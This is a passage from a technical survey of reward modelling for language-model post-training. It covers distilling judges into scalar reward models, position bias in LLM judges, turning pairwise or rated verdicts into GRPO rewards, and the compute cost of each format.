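Asking a capable model only which response is better wastes most of what it could provide. *RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes three further things from the labelling model, which it calls the teacher, to train a scalar reward model.

Two answers from different models usually differ in length, layout and style as well as quality, so a reward model can learn the wrong difference. The labelling process therefore starts with refinement. The teacher writes its own answer, explains what is wrong with the losing answer, and edits the losing answer as little as possible to fix it. In one example, about how to get the last element of a Python list, the losing answer recommends L[0], and the edit changes only that to L[-1].

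The teacher also scores both versions, with the losing answer's score as a fixed anchor for the edited one. These scores set the strength of the preference. In place of the Bradley–Terry loss, training minimises

( (r_w − r_l) − (s_w − s_l) )²

where r is the reward model's score and s the teacher's. A small improvement should thus produce a small gap, and a major correction a large one.

The reward model keeps its text output layer during training and is trained to predict the teacher's answers, so that it does not lose its general language ability. If the two models share a vocabulary, it also learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. If the teacher is a closed model such as GPT-4o, the reward model learns from the text alone.

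Zhou and colleagues used 10,000 instructions and a student model with 3 billion parameters. With GPT-4o as the teacher, ordinary winner labels gave 70.3% on RewardBench. Preference strengths raised this to 72.7%, refinements to 76.8%, and the text training to 79.5%. With only 1,000 instructions, the gap was wider, at 76.1% against 50.3%. In their work on connectivity, Pukdee and colleagues warn that pairs made by editing the loser may not fit the Bradley–Terry model, which is guaranteed to hold when winners and losers are drawn independently. RM-Distiller fits score differences instead, and its results improved with edited pairs.

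The gains carried over to policy training. An 8-billion-parameter Llama policy trained with GRPO on prompts from HH-RLHF scored 20.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark that corrects for length, compared with 17.9% when the reward model was trained only on winners. But GPT-4o was the teacher and also judged this evaluation, so some of the difference may reflect a closer match to GPT-4o's preferences.

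### Human labels that carry reasons

Human labellers can also do more than pick the better answer. *RLBFF*, whose yes-or-no principles were introduced above, builds on a public dataset in which up to three people each wrote a paragraph of feedback on an answer. The language model had to quote the passage that supported each principle it extracted, and Wang and colleagues discarded principles whose quotation did not match the feedback. They also dropped the 13.8% that the feedback described as only partly met. In a check of 126 samples, the majority of three volunteers agreed with the extracted judgement 88.9% of the time. After Wang and colleagues removed duplicates, about 33,000 judgements remained, covering 1,414 different principles.

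Wang and colleagues trained two judges on the same data. The first reads a prompt, an answer and a principle, and its reward is log P(Yes) − log P(No). *RLBFF* calls it a scalar model because it computes only one token, but in this report's terms it is an answer-only judge. The second reasons before it answers. For comparison, they also trained a Bradley–Terry model on preferences between the same answers.

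| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry model | 78.5% | 68.9% | 89.5% |
| Answer-only judge with principles | 83.6% | 76.3% | 91.6% |
| Reasoning judge with principles | 86.2% | 81.4% | 83.8% |

RM-Bench and JudgeBench mostly test whether a model recognises correct answers. PrincipleBench, which Wang and colleagues built from human labels, also tests qualities such as clarity and lack of repetition. The reasoning judge did worst there, possibly because its base model had learned to reason on mathematics and code, where only correctness counts. The judges also had an advantage at test time because each type of question came with a suitable principle. When "accuracy of information" was the only principle, the answer-only judge fell to 81.9% on RM-Bench and 70.9% on JudgeBench. It still did better than the Bradley–Terry model, but it lost most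 of its lead on JudgeBench.

Wang and colleagues then trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with the reasoning judge. Its score on Arena Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult chat prompts, rose from 44.0% to 55.6%. Training with the Bradley–Terry model instead raised it to 47.5%. The two reward models differed in labels, format and base model, so the result does not show how much the principles contributed.

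Training a judge on verdicts alone gives full reward to correct verdicts even when the reasoning behind them is bad. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* uses written critiques to catch these cases. On a dataset with human critiques, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts came with a flawed critique, as did 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from a 7-billion-parameter judge trained on verdicts.

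The method rewards a judge for making the same main points as a human critic. Another language model extracts the core points from both critiques and measures their overlap with an F1 score, which penalises both missing and superfluous points. A wrong verdict gets a reward of 0, and a right one gets 1 plus a bonus if the overlap exceeds 0.5. Wang and colleagues also tried asking a language model directly whether a critique was sound, without showing it the human critique. On 49 cases they had labelled by hand, GPT-5 mini was right 49% of the time this way and 86% of the time when it measured overlap with a human critique. The sample is small, but the gap suggests that the human critiques contained information the model could not supply by itself.

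Most preference datasets contain no critiques. To use these datasets, Wang and colleagues trained a scalar model, MetaRM, on examples with critiques to predict the reward, and kept updating it as the judge changed. MetaRM then supplied the bonus for pairs without critiques. Giving a bonus only to pairs with human critiques worked worse than giving no bonus, perhaps because the judge then received different rewards for equally good work.

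Removing the critique bonus lowered accuracy on all seven test sets. The paper reports an average of 64.8% with the bonus and 61.6% without it, but its seven scores for the full method average 63.4%, so the gain is closer to two points than three. The effect on policies looks larger. Wang and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter policy, one with each judge, and had four other language models compare their answers. The copy trained with the critique-based judge won 52% of the comparisons and lost 39%, and its answers were shorter.

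### Order effects and the errors that spread

When a judge labels pairs, the order of the answers can change the label. Lee and colleagues showed three sizes of PaLM 2 each pair of summaries in both orders. The largest model chose the same position both times, and so a different summary, in 18% of pairs, the middle one in 21%, and the smallest in 56%. In those cases the largest model nearly always chose the first summary, and the smaller two nearly always chose the second.

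Answer order still affects the verdicts of newer models. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested three judges on the same set of summaries, and order changed the result for 142 pairs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 329 with GPT-4o-mini and 908 with Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second answer in almost all of its clear-cut cases. *Writing-Zero* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the first answer 60% of the time. Training a judge on verdicts does not reliably remove this bias. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, changing the order moved one trained reasoning judge's accuracy on a benchmark by 46.2 points. The paper's rubric-based judge, which was trained with the answer order shuffled, stayed stable.

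The usual remedy is to judge every pair in both orders, which doubles the number of judge calls. Lee and colleagues average the two results. If a judge gives the first position a probability of 0.8 both times, answer A gets 0.8 and then 0.2, and the average of 0.5 trains the reward model to score the answers equally. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends recording contradictory verdicts as ties. Developers can also drop such pairs. However, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), order matters most when the answers are close in quality, so this removes many of the comparisons that would teach fine distinctions.

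A scalar reward model scores one answer at a time, so it cannot learn to prefer whichever answer comes first. If the order in the labelling prompt is random, the judge's position bias only adds noise to the training labels, which makes the scores less accurate without favouring any type of answer. If the order is not random, for example because one model's answers always come first, the bias becomes a preference for that model's style.

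A judge's biases about the content of an answer, such as a preference for longer answers, do pass to the scalar model, because its input contains the features the judge responded to. Judging in both orders does not catch these biases, because a judge that favours long answers will choose the longer one each time. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) demonstrates this with 4,200 pairs in which the criteria conflicted and the instructions forbade choosing the answer that won on more of them. The models tested chose the same answer in both orders in 577 verdicts, and all 577 followed the forbidden rule.

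Rating one answer at a time prevents bias from the order of answers, but a rubric still lists its criteria in some order. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), reordering the judge's prompt changed which answer ranked first for 21–38% of prompts, even with the least biased judge.

### What people still have to supply

Human labels remain necessary for finding errors that a judge makes consistently. In the *Skywork-Reward-V2* experiments, Liu and colleagues started from a small trained reward model and added public comparisons that had been checked in different ways. Comparisons checked only by language models raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while those checked by people raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar pairs that people had already labelled improved their result by 0.9 points. The final pipeline uses this method for most of its data, and uses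 human-labelled pairs to choose between versions of the reward model and to find the types of comparison it gets wrong.

The quality of the human annotation mattered as much as having it. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the model by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had notes on what a good answer would need, and 3.2 when they had search engines and other tools as well, including language models. The annotators still had to make the final decision themselves.

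Careful annotation is expensive, so developers have to choose where to use it. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues train a router that sends each comparison to either a person or a language model, which improves label quality. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes statistical methods that combine many biased AI labels with a few good human ones. Lee and colleagues think trained human experts should remain the standard for medicine, law and employment.

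People also have to decide what the labels should measure. Bai and colleagues say they chose their 16 principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research, and recommend that a larger group of stakeholders rewrite them for real use.

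## How does a verdict become a reward for policy optimisation?

GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt. It needs a number for each answer and learns only from the differences between those numbers. A scalar reward model outputs these numbers directly. A generative judge outputs a word, a whole number or a choice between two answers, which developers have to convert into a reward. The conversion can erase real differences in quality or add false ones.

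### One group, three rewards

Suppose the policy writes four stories about bears. A scalar reward model scores them, one judge rates each from 1 to 10, and another judge compares them in pairs. The advantages below use the population standard deviation, which averages the squared deviations over all four stories.

| Story | Scalar score | Advantage | Rating | Advantage | Pairwise wins | Advantage |
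|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 | 1.19 | 8 | 0.58 | 3 | 1.34 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.26 | 8 | 0.58 | 2 | 0.45 |
| C | 1.1 | 0.13 | 8 | 0.58 | 1 | −0.45 |
| D | −0.2 | −1.58 | 6 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.34 |

The scalar scores push the policy strongly towards story A and away from D, and hardly move it on B and C. The ratings train it to avoid whatever went wrong in D, but give it no information about what makes A better than C. The win counts separate all four stories and space them evenly, so C gets a negative advantage even though the scalar model scores it only 0.1 below B.

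If the judge rates all four stories 8, the only update to the policy comes from the KL penalty, if there is one. Win counts avoid such ties when the judge must name a winner in every pair and its choices are consistent. The stories then get 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins even if they are equally good, in which case the policy learns from noise.

### How often rewards tie

Coarse rewards tie more often as the policy improves. If a judge marks answers only as right or wrong, all eight answers in a group get the same mark in 0.8% of groups when the policy succeeds half the time, and in 43% of groups when it succeeds 90% of the time.

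Rubrics reduce the number of ties because the reward adds up verdicts on several criteria. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, measured how many ties remain. They trained two Qwen policies, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, on medical and scientific questions, sampling eight answers to each question. The judge was either a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model or GPT-OSS-20B, a stronger open model from OpenAI. In the standard setup, the judge checked one criterion at a time, writing a critique before answering true or false.

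Their tie rate is the share of answer pairs in a group with identical rewards, averaged over groups. They also report the share of uniform groups, in which all rewards are identical. If six answers score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0, 15 of the 28 pairs tie, a tie rate of 53.6%. But the group is not uniform, so GRPO can still learn from it.

With the standard setup, tie rates ranged from 26% to 38% over the first 80 training steps, and 3–8% of groups were uniform. When the judge instead rated each criterion from 0 to 10, the tie rate fell in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject. Zhang and colleagues then had a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, grade the trained policies on four test sets. The policies trained with 0–10 ratings did better in 10 of 16 comparisons.

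That count is weak evidence, since a fair coin would do at least as well about 23% of the time. Ratings came out ahead in seven of eight comparisons with GPT-OSS-20B, but only three of eight with the small Qwen judge. A finer scale probably helps only when the judge is good enough to use it. In all four settings, GPT-OSS-20B's measured agreement with three stronger models was lower for ratings than for true-or-false verdicts, although the figures are not strictly comparable because the measure gives partial credit for near misses on ratings.

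Checking all the criteria in one call increased ties. The worst case was the small judge on scientific questions, where the tie rate for one policy rose from 26.3% to 63.6% and the share of uniform groups rose from 2.6% to 33.8%. Checking the criteria together produced the better policy in only 6 of 16 comparisons.

The position of the critique had a larger effect than the rating scale. Policies did best, or tied for best, in 12 of 16 comparisons when the judge gave its verdict before its critique, including all eight with the small judge. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge can write a mistaken critique and then follow it to the wrong verdict. That would explain why verdict-first beat critique-first, but not why it usually beat giving a verdict alone. A judge generates text in order, so a critique written after the verdict cannot affect it. The difference between verdict-first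 and verdict-only must therefore come from the wording of the instructions or from chance.

Ties do not explain the result either. With the small judge, verdict-first produced more ties than critique-first in all four settings and still trained better policies. When GPT-OSS-20B gave only verdicts on medical answers, the tie rate was 69.4%, compared with 34.8% in the standard setup. The two resulting policies were practically equal, at 0.262 and 0.261 on one medical test and 0.323 and 0.321 on the other. A high tie rate wastes answers, but the groups with differing scores are apparently still enough to train the policy.

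### Why small differences slow learning

Even without exact ties, a reward model can separate answers too little. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that this slows learning even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly. They measure the separation by the reward variance,

Var[ r(x, y) ] = ½ · E[ ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) )² ]

where y and y′ are two answers that the policy samples independently for the same prompt x. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, and variance on the distance between them. Scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 can rank three stories perfectly and still have almost no variance.

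Their first theorem concerns how long training takes to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. That time is at least proportional to

V^(−1/3)

where V is the reward variance under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore makes the minimum time ten times longer. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the proxy.

The proof starts from the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the parameter change that raises the reward fastest. Language models use a function called softmax to turn internal scores into word probabilities. Earlier work had shown that in such models the gradient shrinks along with the reward variance. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives shrink too, so the gradient cannot grow quickly. This rules out a slow start followed by rapid acceleration, which the earlier result alone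 would allow.

Razin and colleagues' second theorem shows that, for any initial policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that improves the true reward arbitrarily slowly, and another that ranks nearly every pair wrongly but improves it faster. For example, a reward model could put all the mediocre stories in the wrong order but score one excellent story far above them, and the policy would move towards that story. They also prove that the best reward model can differ between policies, because a reward model may give clearly different scores to the answers one policy tends to write but similar scores to those of another.

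The proofs assume exact gradients and extremely small training steps. The comparison between reward models also assumes that the policy has a separate parameter for each possible answer, which no real language model has. Razin and colleagues report that experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, including some that used GRPO, support the theory.

GRPO partly solves this problem by dividing by the standard deviation, which enlarges small differences. But this cannot recover a difference that a rating scale has rounded away, and it enlarges random errors along with real differences.

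### Using the judge's probabilities

The simplest graded reward is the probability of the verdict word, which *Generative Verifiers* used to rank solutions. A pairwise judge also needs something to compare each answer with. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, describe a common solution in which the current policy also writes a reference answer, always choosing its most probable next word. The reward for an answer is then

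r(x, y) = P( "A" | x, y, y_ref )

where the judge reads the new answer y as option A and the reference y_ref as option B.

Using the probability of the verdict as the reward works poorly when the judge reasons first, because the reasoning has usually settled the verdict before the judge writes it. Wang and colleagues trained a pointwise reasoning judge on HelpSteer3, a public dataset of human preferences. Only 11.7% of its verdict probabilities fell between 0.1 and 0.9, while 42.3% were below that range and 46.0% above it. *Constitutional AI* limited its labeller's probabilities because they also clustered near 0 and 1.

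Collapsed probabilities rarely tie exactly, so GRPO still produces an update. Suppose four answers get probabilities of 0.999, 0.998, 0.998 and 0.997. Their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, the same as if the judge had rated them 9, 8, 8 and 7. But the differences in the third decimal place may reflect only how the judge happened to phrase its reasoning.

For ratings, a similar solution is the expected score, which direct RLAIF used. Suppose a judge rates one answer 9 with probability 0.3, 8 with probability 0.6 and 7 with probability 0.1, and rates another answer 8 with probability 0.7 and 7 with probability 0.3. The most probable rating is 8 for both, but their expected scores of 8.2 and 7.7 break the tie. The expected score stops helping if reasoning pushes nearly all the probability onto one rating.

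Averaging the ratings from several runs also breaks ties, and it captures disagreement between different lines of reasoning, which the probabilities within a single run do not show. Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *IRPM* with a 32-billion-parameter judge that writes a critique and then a score from 0 to 10. On pairs from four reward model benchmarks, the judge gave both answers the same score 8.2% of the time with one run, 2.3% with two runs averaged and 0.47% with eight. Accuracy rose from 77.2% with one run to 81.4% with eight, so the finer distinctions were not just noise.

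### Turning comparisons into scores

A pairwise judge can compare every answer in a group with every other. A group of m answers has m(m − 1)/2 unordered pairs, so four answers need 6 comparisons and eight need 28. Each answer's reward is its number of wins or its win rate, and both give the same advantages.

Wang and colleagues argue that a good reward should preserve the order of the answers and reflect how far apart they are in quality, and that win counts do both. Win counts do preserve the order if the comparisons are consistent, but it is doubtful that they reflect the gaps in quality. In any consistent ranking of eight answers, the win counts run from 7 down to 0, whether the answers are nearly identical or vastly different. The difference between two answers' win counts therefore shows how many answers rank between them, but not how much better one is than the other.

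When a judge's preferences among three stories form a cycle, each story has one win and the three tie. Wang and colleagues ask the judge about each pair several times, then repair such cycles using the Kemeny rule, which looks for the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. Suppose A beats B by 7 votes to 1, B beats C by 6 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 3. The repair starts with the most lopsided result and ranks A above B, then B above C. This already places A above C, so the repair discards the 5–3 result. The final order contradicts 8 of the 24 votes, fewer than any other order. In their experiments, leaving out the repair lowered AlpacaEval 2.0 scores by 0.6 points with the smaller models and 1.9 with the larger ones.

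GRPO divides out the scale of the reward, so the number of points per win should not matter on its own. However, training often adds a separate reward for following the required output format, and the points per win then matter because they set the balance between the two rewards. Wang and colleagues gave 0.1 points per win and 1 point for correct format. Results were stable between 0.05 and 0.5 points per win but got worse above 1. They attribute this to amplified noise, but another possible reason is that the points from wins outweigh the format reward.

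An alternative is to compare each answer with a fixed set of anchor answers and count how many it beats. Wang and colleagues generate the anchors in advance from a reference policy. If the anchors came from the policy in training, they would improve as it did, and the same answer would receive a lower reward later. Anchors can also show the size of the gap between answers better than wins within a group can. Two similar answers will tend to beat the same anchors, while a much better answer will beat several that the others lose to. But fixed anchors could become too easy, and once every answer beats all of them, the rewards tie again.

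Anchors save comparisons only when there are few of them, although Wang and colleagues present them as the more efficient method. For a group of eight answers, the limit is three anchors. The paper's main experiments use eight, which takes 64 comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair of answers. More anchors generally improved the policy, but the gains shrank, and results levelled off or fell slightly at 256 anchors.

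Two other methods compare only some of the pairs. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) splits the group into random pairs and judges each pair in both orders. The winner gets a positive reward, which shrinks if the winning answer is longer than the shortest winner in the group, and the loser gets a negative one. If swapping the order changes the verdict, the pair counts as tied and both answers are left out of the update. If every pair ties, the prompt contributes nothing. Leaving out tied pairs avoids training on the judge's position bias. However, each answer is compared with only one other, so a good answer paired with a better one counts as a loser.

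A tournament gives the stronger answers more comparisons. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shuffles eight answers into four matches and sends the winners to two semi-finals and a final. Each win earns a point. One tournament takes only seven comparisons and gives scores of 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, so it cannot distinguish the four answers that lose in the first round. The draw also affects the scores, because the second-best answer has a one in seven chance of meeting the best in its first match and scoring zero. Repeating the tournament with new draws and adding up the points reduces both problems.

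The table shows what each method needs for a group of eight answers.

| Method | Judge calls | Possible rewards |
|---|---|---|
| One rating per answer | 8 | Any point on the rating scale |
| Average of four ratings per answer | 32 | Steps a quarter as large |
| Random pairs, judged in both orders | 8 | Win, loss or no update |
| One tournament | 7 | 0 to 3 |
| Three tournaments | 21 | 0 to 9 |
| All pairs | 28 | 0 to 7 |
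| Eight anchors | 64 | 0 to 8 |

Voting multiplies these numbers. With eight votes per comparison, all pairs take 224 judge calls per prompt and eight anchors take 512.

### What ranking-based rewards add

Wang and colleagues developed ranking-based reward construction (RRC), which covers both win counts and anchors, after noticing that judges that were good at comparing answers gave disappointing results when used to train policies. They trained a scalar reward model and a reasoning judge from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using 40,500 preference examples from HelpSteer3. The judge was clearly better at choosing between answers on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. They then used each to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy with GRPO, taking the judge's verdict probabilities as its rewards. The policy trained with the judge scored 31.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and the one trained with the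 scalar model scored 30.5%, so most of the judge's advantage did not carry over to the policy.

Unlike the scalar model, the judge was also trained on the annotators' written feedback, so its better ranking may come partly from richer data and not only from its format. This makes the small difference between the policies more striking, because neither advantage carried over to them.

Changing only how the judge's verdicts became rewards made a larger difference. The table shows results with 8-billion-parameter reward models and a policy that reasons before it answers. MATH-500 is a set of mathematics problems with known solutions.

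| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard v2 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 27.4% | 6.4% | 38.8% |
| Scalar reward model | 33.2% | 7.4% | 42.0% |
| Judge, verdict probability | 35.8% | 7.8% | 41.2% |
| Judge, win counts | 38.7% | 9.0% | 46.4% |
| Judge, win counts with eight votes | 40.0% | 10.4% | 47.4% |
| Judge, anchors | 39.4% | 11.0% | 47.8% |
| Judge, anchors with eight votes | 41.3% | 11.2% | 48.6% |

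Anchors with a single vote account for 3.6 of the 5.5 points gained on AlpacaEval 2.0, and voting adds the other 1.9. Because ranking uses more judge calls than a single probability, Wang and colleagues also gave the probability method the same number of calls. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, majority voting over repeated verdicts reached 32.8% and averaging the probabilities reached 30.1%. Win counts reached 36.4% and anchors 35.8%, so extra computation alone does not explain the improvement.

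The size of the gain depends on the policy. When the same Llama policy answered without reasoning first, replacing verdict probabilities with anchors and eight votes raised the score only from 32.3% to 34.8%. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy that did reason, and a smaller judge, the score rose from 30.9% to 35.8%.

AlpacaEval 2.0 may favour this kind of training, since its score also comes from a language model choosing between two answers. Wang and colleagues also used that protocol to select checkpoints, with GPT-4o as the judge, before GPT-5 did the final evaluation. The gains on MATH-500 are harder to explain this way because its problems have right answers. The tables give one score per setting, so small differences, such as the 0.7 points between win counts and anchors, may be chance.

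### Compare answers or score them separately?

Yang and colleagues favour comparing answers. They argue that a judge reading one long answer at a time cannot score consistently, and that many answers to the same prompt end up with similar scores. During training, the policy may also satisfy the easy criteria so reliably that they no longer distinguish its answers. The consistency argument is weaker for GRPO, which never compares scores across prompts, but the judge still has to score eight answers to one prompt consistently without seeing them together.

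In a test on research reports, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy searched the web and wrote eight reports for each question, and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judged them against a rubric GPT-4o had written for that question. After one pass through the training data, policies trained with five methods that scored each report separately averaged 39.0 on a benchmark of research tasks, compared with 32.1 for the untrained policy. The policy trained by comparing every pair of reports scored 46.3, and the one trained with three repeated tournaments scored 52.3 with a quarter fewer comparisons.

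The advantage of comparison was less clear after the second pass. GDPO, which scored reports separately, reached 50.7, against 50.6 for comparing all pairs. The ten versions of the tournament ranged from 46.0 to 55.1. Repeating the tournament more often did not reliably help. The version with three repeats, which had led after the first pass, fell from 52.3 to 47.8. This much variation makes it hard to tell how much of the best score came from the tournament design rather than from picking the best of ten runs. The same 72-billion-parameter model judged reports in both training and evaluation, so the policies may have learned its particular preferences.

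*IRPM* defends scoring answers separately. Song and colleagues think the problem lies in how developers train pointwise judges, and they train theirs on pairs with a known preference. The judge scores each answer four times. A score for the preferred answer earns a reward if it exceeds the rejected answer's average by a set margin, and a score for the rejected answer earns a reward if it falls below the preferred answer's average by that margin. The margin is larger when the human annotators' preference was stronger. Song and colleagues also tried rewarding the judge for making the gap as large as possible, but its scores drifted to the extremes and training collapsed.

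Song and colleagues used the finished judge to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy, then tested the policy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Accuracy rose from 47.9% to 54.0%, a larger gain than with a scalar reward model or with RRM-32B, a pairwise judge. RRM-32B compared each of eight answers with four others, for 32 comparisons per prompt, while the pointwise judge needed only 8 calls, one per answer. When they used 32 calls by averaging four scores per answer, accuracy reached 56.6%, higher than with a second pairwise judge, RM-R1. The judges had different training data, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of pointwise versus pairwise judging.

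The two sets of results can both be right. MMLU-Pro questions have correct answers, so a judge can often tell that an answer is wrong without seeing another one. Research reports can be good in many ways, and a judge may need to see two together to notice that one uses its evidence better. Yang and colleagues also used a prompted general-purpose model, while Song and colleagues trained their judge specifically to give higher scores to better answers. Scoring answers separately may work well for a judge with that training, while comparison may be safer for one without it. Neither experiment ran both kinds of judge on both kinds of task, so neither tests this directly.

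## What does each format cost, and which do published pipelines use?

A language model processes an input text in a single pass through the network, but needs another pass for each token it generates. The compute a reward model uses therefore depends mainly on how much text it generates. A scalar reward model generates none and an answer-only judge generates one token, so they use practically the same amount of compute. A reasoning judge may generate a thousand tokens before its verdict, and a pairwise one does so again for each comparison.

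*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) timed an 8-billion-parameter judge that can work with or without reasoning. A verdict took 0.12 seconds without reasoning and 27 seconds with it, about 230 times as long. The gap is smaller in policy training, because a server can run many judgements in parallel and load the model's parameters once for all of them.

### One training step

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on a small open model, describes a realistic batch of 128 prompts with 16 answers each, or 2,048 answers in total. Suppose a prompt has 200 tokens, an answer has 800, and a reasoning judge writes 1,000 tokens per call. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes. The last column compares each format's arithmetic with that of a scalar model of the same size, not counting the judge's instructions.

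| Method | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 2,048 | 2.0 million | 0 | 1 |
| Reasoning judge, one answer at a time | 2,048 | 2.0 million | 2.0 million | 2 |
| Reasoning judge, 16 comparisons per prompt | 2,048 | 3.7 million | 2.0 million | 2.8 |
| Reasoning judge, all 120 pairs per prompt | 15,360 | 27.6 million | 15.4 million | 21 |
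| All pairs in both orders | 30,720 | 55.3 million | 30.7 million | 42 |

Reasoning by itself only doubles the arithmetic. Most of the extra cost comes from comparing every answer with every other.

If the policy is as large as the reward model, writing the answers takes about 1 unit of compute on the same scale, and updating the policy takes about 3, because training runs backwards through the network as well as forwards. The whole step then takes about 5 units with a scalar model, 6 with a reasoning judge that reads one answer at a time, and 25 with one that compares all pairs. The judge's share of the compute falls if the policy reasons at length before answering and the judge reads only the final answer.

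The delay is longer than the arithmetic suggests because a judge has to write its thousand tokens one at a time. In the simplest training setup, the policy also cannot update until the judge has finished its last evaluation.

### Fewer comparisons

Comparing every pair of 16 answers takes 120 comparisons, which NVIDIA considered too many for Nemotron 3 Nano. It instead arranged the answers in a ring and had the judge compare each one only with the next, which reduced the number of comparisons by 87%, to 16. Each answer appears once in first position and once in second, so a constant bias towards one position cancels out in the answer's average score, and the judge doesn't have to compare any pair twice.

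As with random pairs, an answer's result depends on which other answers it is compared with. NVIDIA's judge reduces this problem by also giving each answer its own helpfulness score, which can be high even when the answer loses the comparison.

Developers who want all the pairs can still reduce how much the judge reads. Many comparisons begin with the same prompt and first answer, so a server can store its computation for that shared beginning and reuse it. In the example above, this would halve the number of tokens the judge reads but would not reduce the number it writes.

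### Reasoning only when the judge is unsure

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models to judge pairs of answers in two ways. The judge first computes the probabilities of "A" and "B" as its next token, and stops there if they give a clear verdict. Otherwise, the system adds the word "tie" to the prompt, which the judge is trained to follow with reasoning and a new verdict. Only that word is new, so the judge does not have to process the answers again.

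Whether a verdict is clear depends on two measures. The first is the gap between the probabilities of "A" and "B". The second is the average of −log P over the 20 most likely other tokens, which is low when the judge gives more probability to words that are not verdicts. The judge reasons only if both measures fall below their averages for the training pairs that the quick verdict got right. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter judge.

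| Benchmark | Never reasons | Always reasons | Reasons when unsure | Tokens saved | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.5% | 91.9% | 92.0% | 39.1% | 44.0% |
| RM-Bench | 80.3% | 88.2% | 87.9% | 22.3% | 35.2% |
| JudgeBench | 65.1% | 72.4% | 73.0% | 6.2% | 9.5% |

The savings are relative to a judge that always reasons, and they come with almost no loss of accuracy. The judge decided 5,687 of 14,632 pairs without reasoning and got 214 of them wrong. Reasoning would have corrected only 64 of those errors. On JudgeBench, reasoning corrected 180 verdicts made without it but also overturned 127 correct ones, which helps explain how a judge that reasons less can score slightly higher.

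The savings were smallest on JudgeBench, the hardest of the three benchmarks. In policy training, a judge compares several answers from one policy to the same prompt. These answers are often similar and so hard to tell apart, which means the saving there may be closer to 6% than to 39%. The ring of comparisons saves much more than even 39%.

Xu and colleagues had earlier used a scalar reward model that passed its uncertain cases to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. Some developers may not need a reasoning judge. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), policy quality peaked higher with a trained answer-only judge than with a trained reasoning judge.

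### Turning a judge into a scalar model

Another way to save compute is to run the compute-heavy judge in advance and train a lighter model to imitate it. *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes this for the recommender system of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, where a language model predicts what a customer may want and writes short explanations for the recommendations.

The judge uses separate evaluators to assess each quality of the output, such as its relevance, and a reviewer to combine their findings into a grade of Superior, Average or Bad. Explanations are assessed on seven qualities, so grading one takes eight assessments, including the reviewer's. The developers say they didn't use this judge directly as the reward because it costs too much to run during training and three grades are too coarse.

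The paper's solution, Judge-as-a-Reward, starts from the trained judge and replaces its text output layer with one that outputs a number between 0 and 1. Training uses a loss like the one for groups of answers with a marked best answer. It trains the model to score each Superior output above all the Average and Bad ones in its group, and each Average output above the Bad ones. The model can give different scores to two outputs that the judge would both call Average. The labels don't determine which of the two should score higher, so the quality of these finer distinctions depends on how well the model generalises.

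Human evaluators accepted 40.7% of the policy's explanations as high quality when it was trained with this reward model, compared with 37.6% when the scalar model learned from each output separately and 36.0% for the previous version of the whole system. The developers do not report how much computation the distillation saved, and the 60% cut in GPU use that they advertise comes from changes to the recommender itself. They also do not compare the result with a policy trained directly on the judge's grades, so the loss from distillation is unknown. Direct RLAIF did better than distillation in the experiments of Lee and colleagues, but with a judge whose pairwise labels were poor.

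### NVIDIA's change of format

NVIDIA's publications on its open models show that it changed from one format to the other. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used a scalar reward model with 72 billion parameters, trained with the Bradley–Terry loss in a single pass over 82,000 preference pairs. NVIDIA preferred a large model because smaller ones were more influenced by style and less robust to unfamiliar answers. Policy training took about 800 steps, with 128 prompts per step and 8 answers per prompt, so it required about 819,000 scores.

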